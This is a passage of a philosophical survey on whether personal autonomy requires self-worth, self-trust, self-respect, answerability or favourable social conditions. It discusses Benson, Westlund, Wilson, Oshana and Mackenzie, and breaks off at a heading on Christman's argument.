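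Benson concludes that the woman in his example has lost the sense of being worthy to act, because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for her conduct. She thinks people may properly expect her to explain herself, but also that anything she said would only be another symptom. Benson adds that shame can have a similar effect, because a deeply ashamed person wants to hide and finds it hard to think clearly. He presented the sense of worth, a weakly substantive requirement, as a condition of free agency, but philosophers have since applied it to autonomy.

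In *Barriers to Self-Rule*, Wald (2010) argues that the women in both stories lose self-trust, not self-worth. The husband in the film attacks his wife's memory and perception and cuts her off from other people's testimony. These are sources of knowledge and have little to do with her moral standing. She could believe that she matters as much as anyone and still think she is going mad. Wald thinks a procedural account can explain the damage, because on Diana Meyers's theory autonomy depends on skills, and people who distrust themselves cannot use those skills well.

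This seems right about the film, and probably about the physician's wife too. But Wald also describes an enslaved man who has accepted his enslavers' view of him. He may trust his memory and reasoning completely and still think he has no authority to answer for what he does. He lacks self-worth in Benson's sense, and restoring his trust in his faculties would not help him.

### Allen's reply

In *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, Allen (2008) tries to show that Christman's kind of test gives the right result after all. If the physician's wife learned that the diagnosis was false, she would surely reject the process that made her withdraw from company. But many ordinary decisions also rest on false information. A man who takes an umbrella because of a mistaken forecast is no less free as a result.

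Allen therefore restricts the facts used in the test. The test becomes whether a person would accept how her motive arose if she knew everything relevant to how her deliberative skills were working. The man with the umbrella used his skills normally on bad information. But the diagnosis damaged what Allen calls the wife's "primary self-esteem", an ability to evaluate one's own abilities, character and conduct. Without it she lacked the confidence to deliberate, and Allen thinks she would reject how her motive arose if she understood this. Benson objected in correspondence that she still has her skills and has only stopped trusting herself to use them. Allen answers that skills she can use only in trivial matters are impaired.

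The same idea explains how excessive self-trust could reduce autonomy. Allen describes a supervisor who gets an insecure employee to do a menial job by regularly telling him he is the only one in the department who can do it properly. If the employee comes to depend on this praise, he may become unable to see himself honestly. Unlike the overconfident investor, he is then under someone else's influence because of his high opinion of himself. Allen also thinks that constantly pointing out a person's real faults, as if she could never change them, can damage her primary self-esteem.

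Allen's account is content-neutral, since he allows that a person can freely choose a life of servitude if she accepts it on reflection. But he assumes that anyone who learned that she could no longer evaluate herself would object. A woman who thinks self-examination is vanity might be glad to have lost the habit. Allen could say that a rational person would not be glad, but then he would be relying on a standard for how people ought to regard themselves, which is the kind of value that weak substantive accounts include. Benson does not limit what people may choose either, so the lack of such limits does not distinguish Allen's account from his.

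Allen also denies that a free person must be able to explain herself to others. His example is Friedrich, who believes he is a hopeless misfit and becomes a hermit. Friedrich cannot make anyone understand his decision, but he can judge himself by his own ideals, and he had planned to withdraw if society became intolerable to him. Friedrich need not be unfree under Benson's condition, which covers only demands that he considers appropriate. He has no demand to meet if he thinks his solitude is nobody else's business. But if he thinks that his family deserves an explanation and that he is unfit to give one, he is more like the physician's wife, and it is less obvious that he is free.

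### Gaslighting without malice

Philosophers still dispute what gaslighting is, and whether a sincere physician can gaslight his wife depends on the answer. On Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's view, the subject of a recent exchange in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, gaslighting consists in presenting a listener with a dilemma. She can believe the speaker, which gives her reason to doubt her own competence, or reject what he says and deal with the consequences of concluding that he is unreliable or even malicious. On this view, the speaker need not intend to undermine her.

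Kirk-Giannini first held that gaslighting requires the speaker to call a *basic* competence into question. Scott Hill's *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* (2024) offers a counterexample. A philosopher complains that her colleagues ignore her because she is a woman, and supports this partly with statistics. They know she is right but tell her that women cannot do advanced statistical reasoning, and she begins to wonder if that is true. This looks like gaslighting, but advanced statistics is not a basic competence. In *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence* (2025), Kirk-Giannini accepts the example and drops the word "basic". He now requires that the speaker's claim, if true, would be good evidence that the hearer lacks competence in some area. Trying to convince somebody that the yellow vase in front of her is blue meets this condition. Telling a palaeontologist that her theory about dinosaurs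 is implausible does not, because competent palaeontologists can be wrong about such things.

This exchange is about gaslighting rather than autonomy, but it supports Benson's assumption that nobody has to act in bad faith. It also suggests why a diagnosis of hysteria is so damaging. If true, the diagnosis would be evidence against a woman's competence in most areas of her life, whereas the philosopher who doubts her statistics can still decide where to live. On Kirk-Giannini's definition, however, gaslighting need not succeed. The victim has to give weight to what the speaker says, but she may still reject it and keep all her self-trust. A doctor can also disbelieve a patient without gaslighting her. Barnes, in *Trust, Distrust, and ‘Medical Gaslighting’*, warns that the concept of gaslighting seems easy to over-apply.

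Daventry, in *Seeing Oneself as a Source of Reasons*, objects that Benson misdescribes many victims, who do hold themselves answerable. When the husband in the film plants his watch in his wife's purse and accuses her of stealing it, she accepts the blame. Benson can fairly reply that a person can consider herself both to blame and incompetent to explain what she did. The wife seems to think this way, since she believes she took the watch but cannot remember doing it.

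*Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy* (2023) argues that self-government requires appropriate trust in others, because autonomous people are open to criticism of their commitments. This openness also exposes them to manipulation. If the physician's wife never listened to her husband about her moods, she would be safe from his diagnosis, but she would also miss anything true he told her.

### Can a diffident person be autonomous?

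Many people doubt themselves and still run their own lives. Wald thinks self-distrust threatens autonomy only when it affects many everyday decisions that the person considers important and she feels unable to overcome it. A teenager who has just left home may distrust himself about nearly everything, but he does not lack autonomy if he can learn to manage. Someone who doubts only his ability to choose groceries does not lack it either.

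People who let others decide for them can also meet these conditions. A woman who knows she is bad with money may hand her accounts to her brother because she trusts her judgment that he is honest and careful. If she distrusted all her judgments, she would have no reason to trust this one, and her brother would be managing her money only because he had offered to.

A person may trust her judgment but distrust her ability to act on it. McLeod describes a nurse with a history of trauma who had agreed to an operation in an infertility programme. The doctor had told her to expect three people in the operating room, but she counted eight, who were laughing and cleaning instruments while she lay exposed. She knew this was unbearable. Nobody forced her to stay, but she could not bring herself to leave, and she begged the anaesthetist to knock her out. Her self-distrust was neither widespread nor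 permanent, since she had joined the programme confident about her limits and later wrote to the doctor to complain. Wald's conditions may correctly describe a person's autonomy over a stretch of life, but self-distrust that lasts only a few minutes can still deprive her of a particular choice.

### The confident conformist

Natalie Stoljar objects to Benson that a woman can have no doubts about her competence to answer for her conduct by an oppressive standard. Benson's student may even buy beauty treatments to improve her sense of worth. A deferential wife may be proud of her role, expect others to judge her by how well she looks after her husband, and be ready to defend everything she does. Both women seem to pass Benson's test.

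Benson could accept this result. His condition would then explain how oppression harms people by making them doubt themselves, but not how it harms those it makes confident in the wrong things. This would still be useful, although it would leave out many of the women whose cases Stoljar wanted to explain. If Benson instead required people to answer to *correct* standards, the conformists would fail his condition, but his account would be hard to distinguish from a strong one.

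McLeod's requirement of justified self-trust looks more promising, since the proud wife may be overrating her ability to judge what matters. But a critic can't show this just by citing her belief in wifely service, because then the content of her values would disqualify her. The critic might find that she has never listened to an objection, or that she is wrong about what happens to wives who live differently, though not every confident conformist will have faults like these.

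Daventry proposes that people are not self-guiding when they fail to see themselves as a source of reasons. She tells the true story of Jane Mickelson, who as a student visited a man she hardly knew and found herself at a party he had told his family was their wedding reception. She played along for most of the weekend because her childhood had taught her that other people's comfort mattered more than her own. Daventry thinks that some wives who defer to their husbands lack autonomy for the same reason. But Mickelson was deeply uncomfortable the whole time, and said she had felt like a hypnotised person. A wife who is proud of deferring has no such discomfort to ignore, and if someone asks her why she lives as she does, she may reply that she enjoys it, which is a reason of her own.

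## Does autonomy require self-respect, or only readiness to answer for oneself?

A proud wife may trust her own judgment and defend her way of life to anyone who asks, but count her interests for less than her husband's. If this makes her less autonomous, the reason must be her view of what she is owed, since she doesn't doubt her competence. Some philosophers therefore make self-respect a condition of autonomy. Others think it is enough that she is ready to answer for how she lives.

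### Hill on servility

In *Servility and self-respect* (1991), a reprint of his 1973 essay about the Deferential Wife, Hill tries to explain why servility seems to be as much a vice as arrogance, even though other people seem to have no right to complain if a servile person sacrifices only her own interests. He looks for an answer in the idea, unfashionable when he wrote, that people have duties to themselves.

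Hill later explained that a servile person fails to appreciate her equal rights either by being unaware of them or by knowing about them but valuing them too little. Either way, she lets others violate them at will or gives them up too readily. Drawing on Kant, Hill argues that this is a moral failing because anyone who respects morality will respect the equal standing it gives to everybody, including herself.

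The wife's mistake is that she gives her own wishes too little weight. She does not think women are less able than men. When feminists appeal to her, she readily agrees that women are the mental and physical equals of men, if not their superiors. She adds that nobody is trampling on her rights, because she is glad to serve.

Hill's essay has two other servile characters, whom Wilson (2020) also discusses in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*. One is a Black man who is grateful for less than white people get because he thinks he is owed less. The other is a self-deprecator, who has behaved badly and concludes that people may use him as they like. The self-deprecator needs to see that bad conduct does not take away a person's basic rights, but he doesn't need a higher opinion of his character, because he is right about his behaviour. Robin Dillon's *What's a Woman Worth?* distinguishes recognition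 self-respect, which means regarding oneself as everyone's moral equal, from evaluative self-respect, which depends on what kind of person one is. Hill's essay is about recognition self-respect, and he later accepted that it leaves out the evaluative kind.

A person can also defer to others without being servile. A worker who says "yes, sir" to keep his job may know exactly what he is owed. Wilson reports Carol Hay's view that people who cannot safely resist mistreatment show enough self-respect if they recognise that it is wrong. Bernard Boxill thinks that a powerless person who respects himself will also feel driven to protest. Wilson's example is the Black sanitation workers who went on strike in Memphis in 1968, carrying signs that read "I AM A MAN".

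All this concerns a vice, and people with vices can still govern themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless lists Hill among the strong substantive theorists, because he thinks people who choose subservience make a special kind of moral mistake. Concluding that these people lack autonomy requires the further premise that people who do not respect themselves do not fully govern themselves.

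### From a vice to a condition of autonomy

Wilson defends that premise. On her account, a choice lacks autonomy to the degree that a failure of self-respect motivates it. People can fail to respect themselves as persons, whose plans and desires matter as much as anyone else's; as rational agents, for example by never asking whether their reasons are any good; or as individuals, by disregarding the values and talents that make them who they are.

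The Deferential Wife fails in the first way. Her choice to move to a new city is not fully autonomous if she makes it because she thinks her friendships count for less than her husband's career, but it may be if she moves because she is bored and would like to live by the sea. Wilson also discusses a woman who grew up believing that women cannot manage their own affairs, and who lets her husband run her life. Both her lack of confidence and the norm she has absorbed seem to be part of the problem. Benson's condition explains only the lack of confidence and Stoljar's only the norm, but Wilson can explain both, because each keeps the woman from respecting herself.

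Wilson also intends the account to cover cult members. She describes a woman, once independent and ambitious, who becomes infatuated with a religious leader and gives up her goals to live simply in a cooperative. The woman may think his plans matter more than hers, or she may have stopped examining her reasons because he has taught her that she cannot judge them. Another member might have thought carefully before joining and still consider herself the leader's equal. Wilson's account can treat the two women differently even though they live the same way.

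The self-respect requirement would have more trouble with a leader who flatters his followers. Suppose he teaches them that each of them has infinite worth and a brilliant mind, but controls everything they read and hear. A follower might respect herself greatly and spend hours every day reflecting on what he lets her see. If she is not autonomous, the best explanation is that he has manipulated her reflection, and a procedural theorist can say that too.

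Wilson's most direct argument for the premise is that nobody can be guided by something without respecting it. She relies on Stephen Darwall's idea that we respect a thing by giving it appropriate weight when we decide what to do, as a climber respects a dangerous mountain. So a person who does not respect herself in this sense cannot be guided by herself. This seems right about her own conclusions, because she will not act on them if she gives them no weight. But it does not follow that she must think her interests matter as much as other people's. A king's adviser may rely entirely on his own judgment and still believe that his comfort, or even his life, matters far less than the king's. He guides himself, but by Hill's standard he lacks self-respect.

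Wilson also compares a lack of self-respect to coercion. Some of Luker's subjects thought that a woman could lose her worth by behaving immodestly. Wilson suggests that someone who believes this is much like someone under threat, since the alternative is unacceptable to her. However, people with firm principles often feel that they would be worthless if they betrayed a friend, and we tend to admire them for knowing their own minds. Wilson could answer that self-respecting people know their worth is not at stake. But that would make the others' problem a mistake about their worth, which again raises Garnett's question of why a mistake about value should be a failure to govern oneself.

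The account also applies to many people who are not servile. On Wilson's view, a woman who does a mind-numbing job and watches bad television every evening is not fully autonomous if she does this because she doesn't value her mind. Wilson makes this easier to accept by allowing that a choice can be autonomous in one respect and not in another.

### Westlund's two women

On Andrea Westlund's account, as Herr explains it in *Islamist Women’s Agency and Relational Autonomy*, an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable to other people's criticism of the commitments she acts on. The account does not require her to hold any particular view of her own worth. She need not be good at debating, have examined her commitments rigorously, or be able to give reasons on demand, and she may answer the criticism in her own head.

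Westlund does not require an autonomous person to answer everyone. She counts a challenge as legitimate only if the critic's relationship to the person makes sense of the concern and the kind of reply invited is sensitive to context. A tourist who demands to know why a woman wears a veil may not deserve an answer, but her sister, who wonders whether she is happy, probably does.

Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who accept the same subordinate position. One is prepared to respond to other people's criticisms, even if nobody convinces her, and the other is not. Westlund considers only the first autonomous. She thinks that if a woman accepts her subordination freely and authentically, it would be a mistake to infer from the subordination alone that she does not govern herself.

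Herr points out that these women are based on Oshana's invented example of a woman under the Taliban, and doubts that many real women resembled her. Most Afghan women resisted the Taliban's rules, openly or subtly, and some of the minority who supported the rules had the power to impose them on other women. This is a good reason not to treat either woman as typical of religious women, but it does not refute Westlund, whose argument requires only that such a pair be possible.

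Westlund contrasts the responsive woman with deeply deferential people, whose only basis for deferring is itself deferential. If someone asks a deeply deferential wife why she always does what her husband wants, she can only refer the question back to what he thinks. Westlund concludes that the concerns behind her reasoning control her.

She uses the Deferential Wife as her main example of this, but Hill's description leaves room for doubt. The wife he describes answers the feminists herself. She tells them that a woman's proper role is to serve her family and that she is happy doing it, and she apparently does not have to ask her husband what to say. She may only be repeating what she learned as a girl. But if she is really considering their objections, she looks more like Westlund's responsive woman, and would be autonomous on Westlund's account but not on Wilson's.

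Whether Westlund's account counts a cult member as autonomous depends on what it means to "take up" a criticism. A sect may train its recruits to answer every common objection, so that they reply more fluently than most people could about their own beliefs. To count them as non-autonomous, Westlund would have to say that a person must not only answer a criticism but also let it bear on what she thinks. This requirement is reasonable, but it makes her account more like procedural ones, which require the ability to genuinely reconsider.

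One advantage of Westlund's account is that other people can find out whether someone is autonomous by talking to her. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, argues that the account can help when a person's own experience of her autonomy conflicts with other people's verdict. Critics object that the account is too permissive. Rocha (2011), in *Overly Wide Scope*, argues that it allows people with internalized sexism or racism to count as autonomous. Westlund deliberately accepts that such people can be autonomous, so this objection will persuade only those who already share Stoljar's feminist intuition.

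### Are there values hidden in answerability?

By 2005, Benson had developed his earlier idea of worthiness into a view similar to Westlund's. He holds that autonomous people treat themselves as answerable for what they do and claim the authority to speak for themselves. The main difference is that Benson also requires them to regard themselves as fit and worthy to have this authority, which makes his account weakly substantive. Westlund calls hers formal because it does not require anyone to accept or reject a particular way of justifying herself.

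In a symposium on her paper (Benson, Christman and colleagues 2011), Benson doubted that her account could remain neutral. According to the Stanford entry, he argued that to hold oneself answerable in a real situation is to "apply in that situation some normative expectation to oneself". When the responsive woman takes her sister's question seriously, for example, she accepts that she owes her sister an explanation and that some explanations would be better than others.

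Westlund can agree with this and still claim to be neutral, because she leaves it to each person to supply the expectations. One woman may answer from scripture and another by pointing to her children's happiness. Westlund has more difficulty staying neutral about which challenges are legitimate. If each woman decides for herself who is entitled to ask, a wife who thinks that only her husband may question her can ignore everyone else and still count as autonomous, even though the account was supposed to exclude her. If there is instead a fact about who is entitled to ask, the account contains a norm about whom people owe explanations to. Benson therefore seems to be right, although such a norm would not restrict what anyone may choose.

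It is also unclear whether answerability belongs to autonomy or to responsibility. Stoljar suggested in the same symposium that Westlund might stop describing autonomy as owning one's motives, and Westlund was open to this in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*. She had never been much drawn to the idea of a true self, and had spoken of ownership mainly because it suggests that a person is responsible or answerable for her motives. But this makes it less clear that she is describing self-government, and Benson had already revised his early theory to keep autonomy and responsibility apart.

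Autonomy and readiness to answer for oneself can each occur without the other. Suppose a gang forces a shopkeeper to hide stolen goods by threatening his son. The shopkeeper may feel that he must answer to his neighbours for what he did, but he hardly governed himself when he did it. Now suppose a woman examines her faith for ten years, hears every objection her friends can think of, and then resolves never to discuss it again. Her faith seems to be her own, although she is no longer willing to answer for it.

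Westlund could handle the shopkeeper by adding that autonomy requires freedom from coercion. The believer is a harder case. Westlund might reply that the believer was answerable when she formed her commitment, or that she stopped governing herself when she refused to discuss it further. The first reply makes autonomy depend on a person's history, as Christman's account does. The second is plausible only if the believer would now ignore even criticism she recognized as serious.

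*The Deferential Wife Revisited* gives another reason to keep the questions separate. It rejects Susan Wolf's argument that circumstances can determine a servile person's reasons and Sarah Buss's argument that circumstances can excuse her. Even if both arguments fail and the wife is to blame, it does not follow that she governs her own life.

### Is there room between strong and procedural accounts?

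The Stanford entry gives self-respect as a standard example of a weak substantive requirement, but it classes Hill's account, which is also about self-respect, as strong. This looks like a slip, but it may reflect a real difficulty with the category.

If autonomy requires self-respect, and self-respect includes the belief that one is the moral equal of everyone else, then nobody can autonomously act on the belief that she matters less than her husband. This makes the account strong by Benson's definition, which covers limits on the values people can act on as well as on their preferences. The wife could still autonomously prefer to serve for a different reason, as a defender of the weak classification might point out, but several accounts usually called strong allow this too. Anita Superson's requirement about equal worth, for example, does not count against the autonomy of a woman who cooks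 dinner every night because she likes cooking.

Wilson's account comes even closer to a strong one when she explains respect for oneself as an individual. She wants to allow that people can do wrong autonomously, and argues that self-respecting people need not be particularly good. But she thinks they must have goals that others could recognise as worth living by. She says that a man who mainly wanted to make money, with little regard for anyone else, would be deceiving himself if he thought his goal met this standard. If self-respect requires such goals and autonomy requires self-respect, he is less autonomous because of what he wants.

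Removing the moral content causes the opposite problem, because most procedural theorists can accept a self-respect requirement if it means only that a person takes her own reasoning seriously enough to act on it. Diana Meyers, whose account of autonomy as a set of skills is usually called procedural, already says that people need self-respect to exercise those skills. Critics have asked whether her account is still value-neutral, and Benson says it has "weak normative substance". But she places no limit on the lives autonomous people can choose. If self-respect matters to her only because the skills fail without it, she does not need to claim that autonomous people must be right about their own moral worth.

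Benson's 2005 view seems to fall between these positions. He requires more than working skills, since a person must think that she is entitled to speak for herself, but less than a belief in moral equality. The king's adviser can meet this condition, because he may think that his life matters less than the king's and still think that his decisions are his to make and explain. The condition does exclude the belief that one has no business deciding anything for oneself. But it is much easier to see why that belief would interfere with self-government than why greed or an undervalued friendship would.

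A weak account of this kind is stable, but only because it asks for so little that the proud wife still counts as autonomous.

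## Can a contented person lack autonomy because of her circumstances?

The proud wife trusts herself and can answer for how she lives, but her husband may still control the money and decide where they live. If she does not govern her life, the reason may be her circumstances. Marina Oshana defended this idea in an article, *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), and a book, *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006). She objects to theories that consider only a person's mind, because she thinks someone can be content with her life, and have thought hard about it, without being in charge of it.

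### Oshana's conditions

The power and authority that Oshana requires must be "de facto", or real, and a person must hold them over time. A woman's legal right to leave her husband does not give her this power if he would hunt her down.

Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, explains that some of Oshana's conditions are internal and others external. The internal ones resemble those of other theories. A person must be able to understand and evaluate herself and to reason competently about her ends and how to reach them. Her capacity to reflect must not have been disabled. She must regard herself as worthy of directing her life, much as Benson requires. She must also acknowledge the central features of her identity, even if she wishes they were different.

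The external conditions concern her position among other people. She needs what Oshana calls regulative control, which means that she could act differently and can manage the main parts of her life even if somebody tries to coerce her. She needs an adequate range of options, at least one of which does not amount to giving up her autonomy. She must also be substantively independent, though she may still rely on others. This means that she has enough material and psychological resources, and that she can pursue goals that people with authority over her do not share, without risking a reprisal serious enough to stop her. It also means that others may not require her to take responsibility for their needs, unless her role makes this reasonable.

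The word "reasonable" makes the account depend on a moral judgment. A father who has to feed his baby at night can still be autonomous, because we can reasonably expect a parent to do that. It is harder to say whether a woman is autonomous if her brothers expect her, as the only daughter, to give up her job and nurse their mother. To decide, we need a view about what family members owe one another.

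Baumann shows how far Oshana's account is from Christman's theory by describing two people, Hanna and Peter, who both want to outdo everyone they meet. Hanna doesn't mind being like this, but Peter feels alienated from it, so on Christman's theory only Hanna can be autonomous in her competitiveness. But suppose Hanna lives among people who would never let her stop competing, and she has no realistic way to leave. On Oshana's account she is then not autonomous, while Peter may be if he meets the other conditions.

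### The contented slave and the subservient woman

Oshana allows that someone could "knowingly, willingly, and freely" choose a life of bondage, as Lee quotes her. But once he is a slave, he lacks control over his life, even if his master never punishes him, because the master can do as he likes with him. Suppose Reed is a kind owner who lets Tomas garden all day, and Tomas is happy. Tomas still gardens only because Reed allows it, and if Reed decides to send him to a mine, Tomas will have to go.

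Oshana also attributes the Deferential Wife's lack of autonomy to her relations with other people and the institutions of her society, not to her wants. If she came to want an equal say and nothing else changed, her husband would still control the money and her neighbours would still expect her to obey him. She would be less happy but have no more power than before.

Oshana also describes an opposite case, in which a newly released prisoner is rational and competent, and nobody controls his daily life, but he longs to be back in prison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oshana considers him autonomous, because wanting someone else to direct his life does not put anyone in charge of it. If he broke a shop window to get sent back, and a judge imprisoned him, he would lose his autonomy even though he wanted to return.

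These cases show why Oshana's account is content-neutral in one sense, since no desire or value disqualifies a person from autonomy, however servile it is. Christman denies that such accounts are content-neutral, and on that basis charges them with perfectionism. He means that they exclude certain ways of life, such as slavery, whatever the person living that way thinks of it. Both descriptions are accurate, because Oshana's account restricts only how autonomous people live.

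Oshana's neutrality about wants is less secure than the prisoner's case suggests. Herr reports that Oshana also says, in a 2003 article, that an autonomous person must not be disposed to impose impediments on herself. A man who longs for his cell seems to have that disposition. If he is autonomous, the requirement can't apply to his longings, and Oshana would do better to apply it only to people who have actually given up control.

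### The Taliban Woman

Oshana's most disputed case is a woman living in Afghanistan under the Taliban before 2001. She may not earn her own living. Her children's father has legal custody of them, which passes to his male relatives if he dies, and she has no say in their schooling. She must wear a burqa in public and may travel only with a male relative and with permission from a male relative or religious elder. She knows that she will be punished swiftly and harshly for any show of independence. Oshana supposes that the woman has reflected on all this and accepts it, because she believes that the Quran requires it and that living this way gives her worth.

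Oshana concedes that the woman's decision to embrace this role, considered as a single choice, might have been autonomous. But the woman does not live autonomously afterward, because she can live as she thinks right only as long as the men around her want the same thing. If her brother-in-law decided that pious women should not visit their sisters, she would have to stop visiting hers, whatever she thought the Quran required.

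Her endorsement does not change her position, because another woman who hated these rules would have to obey them too. But critics can reply that endorsement makes a great difference to how the two women live, since one believes in the rules she follows and the other despises them. Oshana can explain what the women have in common, but her conditions leave out this difference, which is exactly what procedural theorists want to capture.

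A monk under a vow of obedience is harder to judge by these conditions. His abbot tells him when to rise and what work to do, and he owns nothing. If autonomy depends on who actually directs a person's days, he lacks it. But nobody will punish him if he leaves, so he may have regulative control. Helen's position is similar, since she could stop obeying Mark whenever she liked. Oshana's remarks on slavery suggest that autonomy depends on whether a person can take back control, which a slave cannot do. Helen and the monk would then be autonomous, provided that leaving would not make them destitute. That result is reasonable, but it means that fewer deferential lives lack autonomy on Oshana's account than readers might expect.

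A conscientious objector who has gone to prison rather than fight poses the opposite difficulty. He looks like a model of self-government because he has acted on his deepest convictions and given up a great deal to do so. But his guards decide when he eats and whom he sees, so by Oshana's conditions he is not autonomous until he gets out. This is easier to accept once we separate his refusal, which was his own, from the life he now leads. We admire him partly because he knew how much control over his life he would lose.

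### Options and power

Joseph Raz, who invented the woman hounded by a beast, paired her with a man who has fallen into a pit and will stay there for the rest of his life, with enough food to live without suffering. He can decide whether to eat now or a little later, or whether to scratch his ear, but never anything important. The hounded woman has only important decisions to make. Raz thinks neither is autonomous, because adequate options have to include both large and small matters.

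Susan Brison also makes autonomy depend on options, but adds that the number of options a person has depends partly on the kind of society she lives in. Her view is therefore more useful than Raz's examples for thinking about oppression. A society that lets a woman choose her curtains but not her occupation can leave her in a situation like Raz's pit.

A person can have few options without being in anyone's power, like the man in the pit. Tomas is in Reed's power, but he could have a rich choice of books, friends and pastimes for as long as Reed stays generous, perhaps more than a poor man whom nobody owns. An account that considers only options would then have to count Tomas as more autonomous than the poor man. Oshana can explain why he is not, because he has all these options by Reed's permission. She also requires adequate options, so on her account the man in the pit lacks autonomy too,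 because he has too few.

The distinction bears on Baumann's objection that Oshana may have merged autonomy with positive freedom, roughly a person's actual ability to direct her life. If the two are the same, we do not need both words. We could instead say that the Taliban Woman governs herself as far as her will is concerned but is terribly unfree.

Oshana could answer by appealing to the history of the word "autonomy", which the Greeks applied to cities that made their own laws. A city does not govern itself if a foreign king can overrule its laws at will, even if its citizens like every law he has let stand. Hardly anyone would call such a city self-governing but unfree.

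The comparison with a self-governing city supports Oshana's account best when one person is in another's power. It supports her account less in cases of poverty or accident, since a city too poor to build a harbour may still make its own laws. The charge that she merges two concepts is therefore stronger against her requirements about resources and options than against her requirement of regulative control.

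### Resisters and the pious

Diana Meyers objects that some people flourish under oppression because they enjoy fighting it. She calls them "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters". Khader (2020) notes that philosophers disagree completely about such people. Meyers sees a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while Oshana sees the same person as a central example of someone who has lost it.

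Suppose that a woman under the Taliban runs a secret school for girls in her cellar for five years. Oshana could allow that each of the woman's decisions about the school is autonomous, but this understates her achievement, because the school gives direction to her whole life. Oshana could better reply that the woman is fighting for a power she does not have. An informer could quickly get the school closed, and she would hardly take such risks if she already controlled her own affairs. That is true, but Meyers is also right that the woman governs herself in a way that her more timid neighbours do not, and an account concerned only with power gives us no way to describe this difference.

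Herr's objection concerns religious women. Herr doubts that the Taliban Woman resembles many real Afghans, and thinks philosophers should consider actual women. Herr's example is the Egyptian mosque movement, which the anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied. Its members meet in mosques to teach one another how to live piously. They practise modesty, patience in hardship and fear of God until these become second nature. The movement has given women a public religious role they did not have before, although only men may preach sermons or lead prayers.

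Herr expects Oshana to deny these women autonomy for taking on "unreasonable conformist attitudes and role expectations". In Herr's view, this would show that autonomy is an ideal of modern liberal societies and not a standard for judging everyone's agency. The women are exercising a moral capacity to tell right from wrong and to shape themselves accordingly. Mahmood compares them to a pianist who submits to a painful regime of practice to play well.

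The comparison with the pianist helps Oshana. A pianist who practises eight hours a day is not in anyone's power if she can stop and go home. Likewise, if a member of the mosque movement could stop attending without losing her children or her livelihood, she has the kind of control Oshana requires, however strictly she disciplines herself. If her husband could forbid her to attend, she lacks some of that control because of his power over her, not because of her piety. Herr's prediction depends on the requirement that people not impose impediments on themselves, which gives Oshana another reason to limit that requirement.

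### Status without damage

Rebekah Johnston agrees with Oshana that the problem lies outside the person. According to Lee, she criticises a "damage model" on which oppression reduces people's autonomy by harming their capacities. On that model, a woman whose confidence and judgment are intact has lost nothing, and the remedy for a woman whose capacities are damaged is to repair them. Johnston thinks the harm lies in social status. Society treats members of some groups as people whom others may violate, which is why men can harass women and people who are not trans can harass trans people. This status constrains their autonomy even if their capacities are undamaged.

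If two colleagues leave the office at midnight, the man might walk home through the park while the woman, who is no more timid, pays for a taxi. Nobody has threatened her, and she has judged the risk correctly. Johnston can explain why she has less control over her evening than he does, which a theory about self-trust cannot. But it would be an exaggeration to say that she does not govern her life. Status of this kind affects nearly all women to some extent, so Johnston's point is most plausible as a claim about degrees of autonomy.

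### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Catriona Mackenzie suggests that these philosophers have been describing different parts of one concept. Self-determination is having the opportunities to make and carry out important decisions about one's life. Self-governance is having the skills and capacities to do so. Self-authorization is regarding oneself as having the authority to do so. Oshana's account concerns self-determination, the theories of Friedman and Meyers concern self-governance, and accounts based on answerability concern self-authorization. Lee adds that Mackenzie takes the three to affect one another causally, and that a person can be autonomous to some degree without satisfying all of them.

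The Taliban Woman has very little self-determination, but she may reason well and consider herself entitled to speak for her way of life. The physician's wife whom Benson describes has lost self-authorization, and more opportunities would not help her much while she thinks she is mad. Mackenzie's distinctions show that the two women need different things. Calling both of them "not autonomous" would hide this difference.

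Distinguishing dimensions of autonomy may not settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether any of the dimensions is necessary or sufficient for autonomy, and whether someone who satisfies only one could be fully autonomous. Oshana and Christman could agree about how much of each dimension the Taliban Woman has and still disagree about whether she is autonomous. They could stop using the word "autonomous" if nothing depended on whether it applied to her.

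Baumann advises starting with the purpose for which we want the concept of autonomy, and for some purposes Mackenzie's distinctions settle the matter. If the Taliban Woman refuses an operation, her doctor needs to know whether she understands the decision and has made up her own mind, so her self-governance matters most. If a lawyer wants to show that the regime wrongs her, her lack of self-determination is the relevant fact, and her contentment does not excuse the regime. Oshana and Christman can both be right in these cases because they are answering different questions.

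But two dimensions of autonomy can matter for the same purpose and support opposite conclusions. Suppose that the woman's brother-in-law asks her to sign over her inheritance to him. She thinks he should have it and would sign even if she were free to refuse, but she is not free to refuse. Her signature expresses her own considered view, yet she had no power to prevent the transfer. Friedman and Oshana would probably disagree about whether he may rely on her signature, and distinguishing self-governance from self-determination does not settle which of them is right.

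## Are substantive accounts perfectionist, and does that count against them?

Many liberals would take seriously Christman's charge that Oshana's account is perfectionist. Perfectionists hold that some ways of living are objectively better than others, and liberals worry about what a government with this belief would do to people who live differently. But philosophers call several different views "perfectionist", and some of them are not about what governments may do.

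### From a definition to a policy

A definition can contain values without recommending them. Nobody can explain what "chivalrous" means without mentioning courtesy and honour, but someone can use the word correctly and think chivalry is silly. Similarly, Oshana can define autonomy partly by what it is reasonable to expect of people without claiming that everyone ought to be autonomous. Claiming that an autonomous life is objectively better goes further, because it implies that a contented slave is missing something good even if he doesn't want it. Political perfectionism is the separate claim that the state may promote such lives. For example, someone might think that music makes a life better and still oppose funding an orchestra through taxes.

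Stoljar (2017), in *Relational Autonomy and Perfectionism*, similarly distinguishes ethical from political perfectionism, starting from the view that there are objective goods, which are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Ethical perfectionism adds that people ought to protect and promote objectively good lives. Political perfectionism holds that, other things being equal, we should favour the institutions and policies that best promote the good. Lovett and Whitfield (2013), in *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, define perfectionist principles in this political sense, as those on which the state should encourage or discourage particular conceptions of the good. This need not involve force. A state that subsidises opera may be acting on a view about what is worth doing, just as a state that bans a religion may be.

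### Christman's argument

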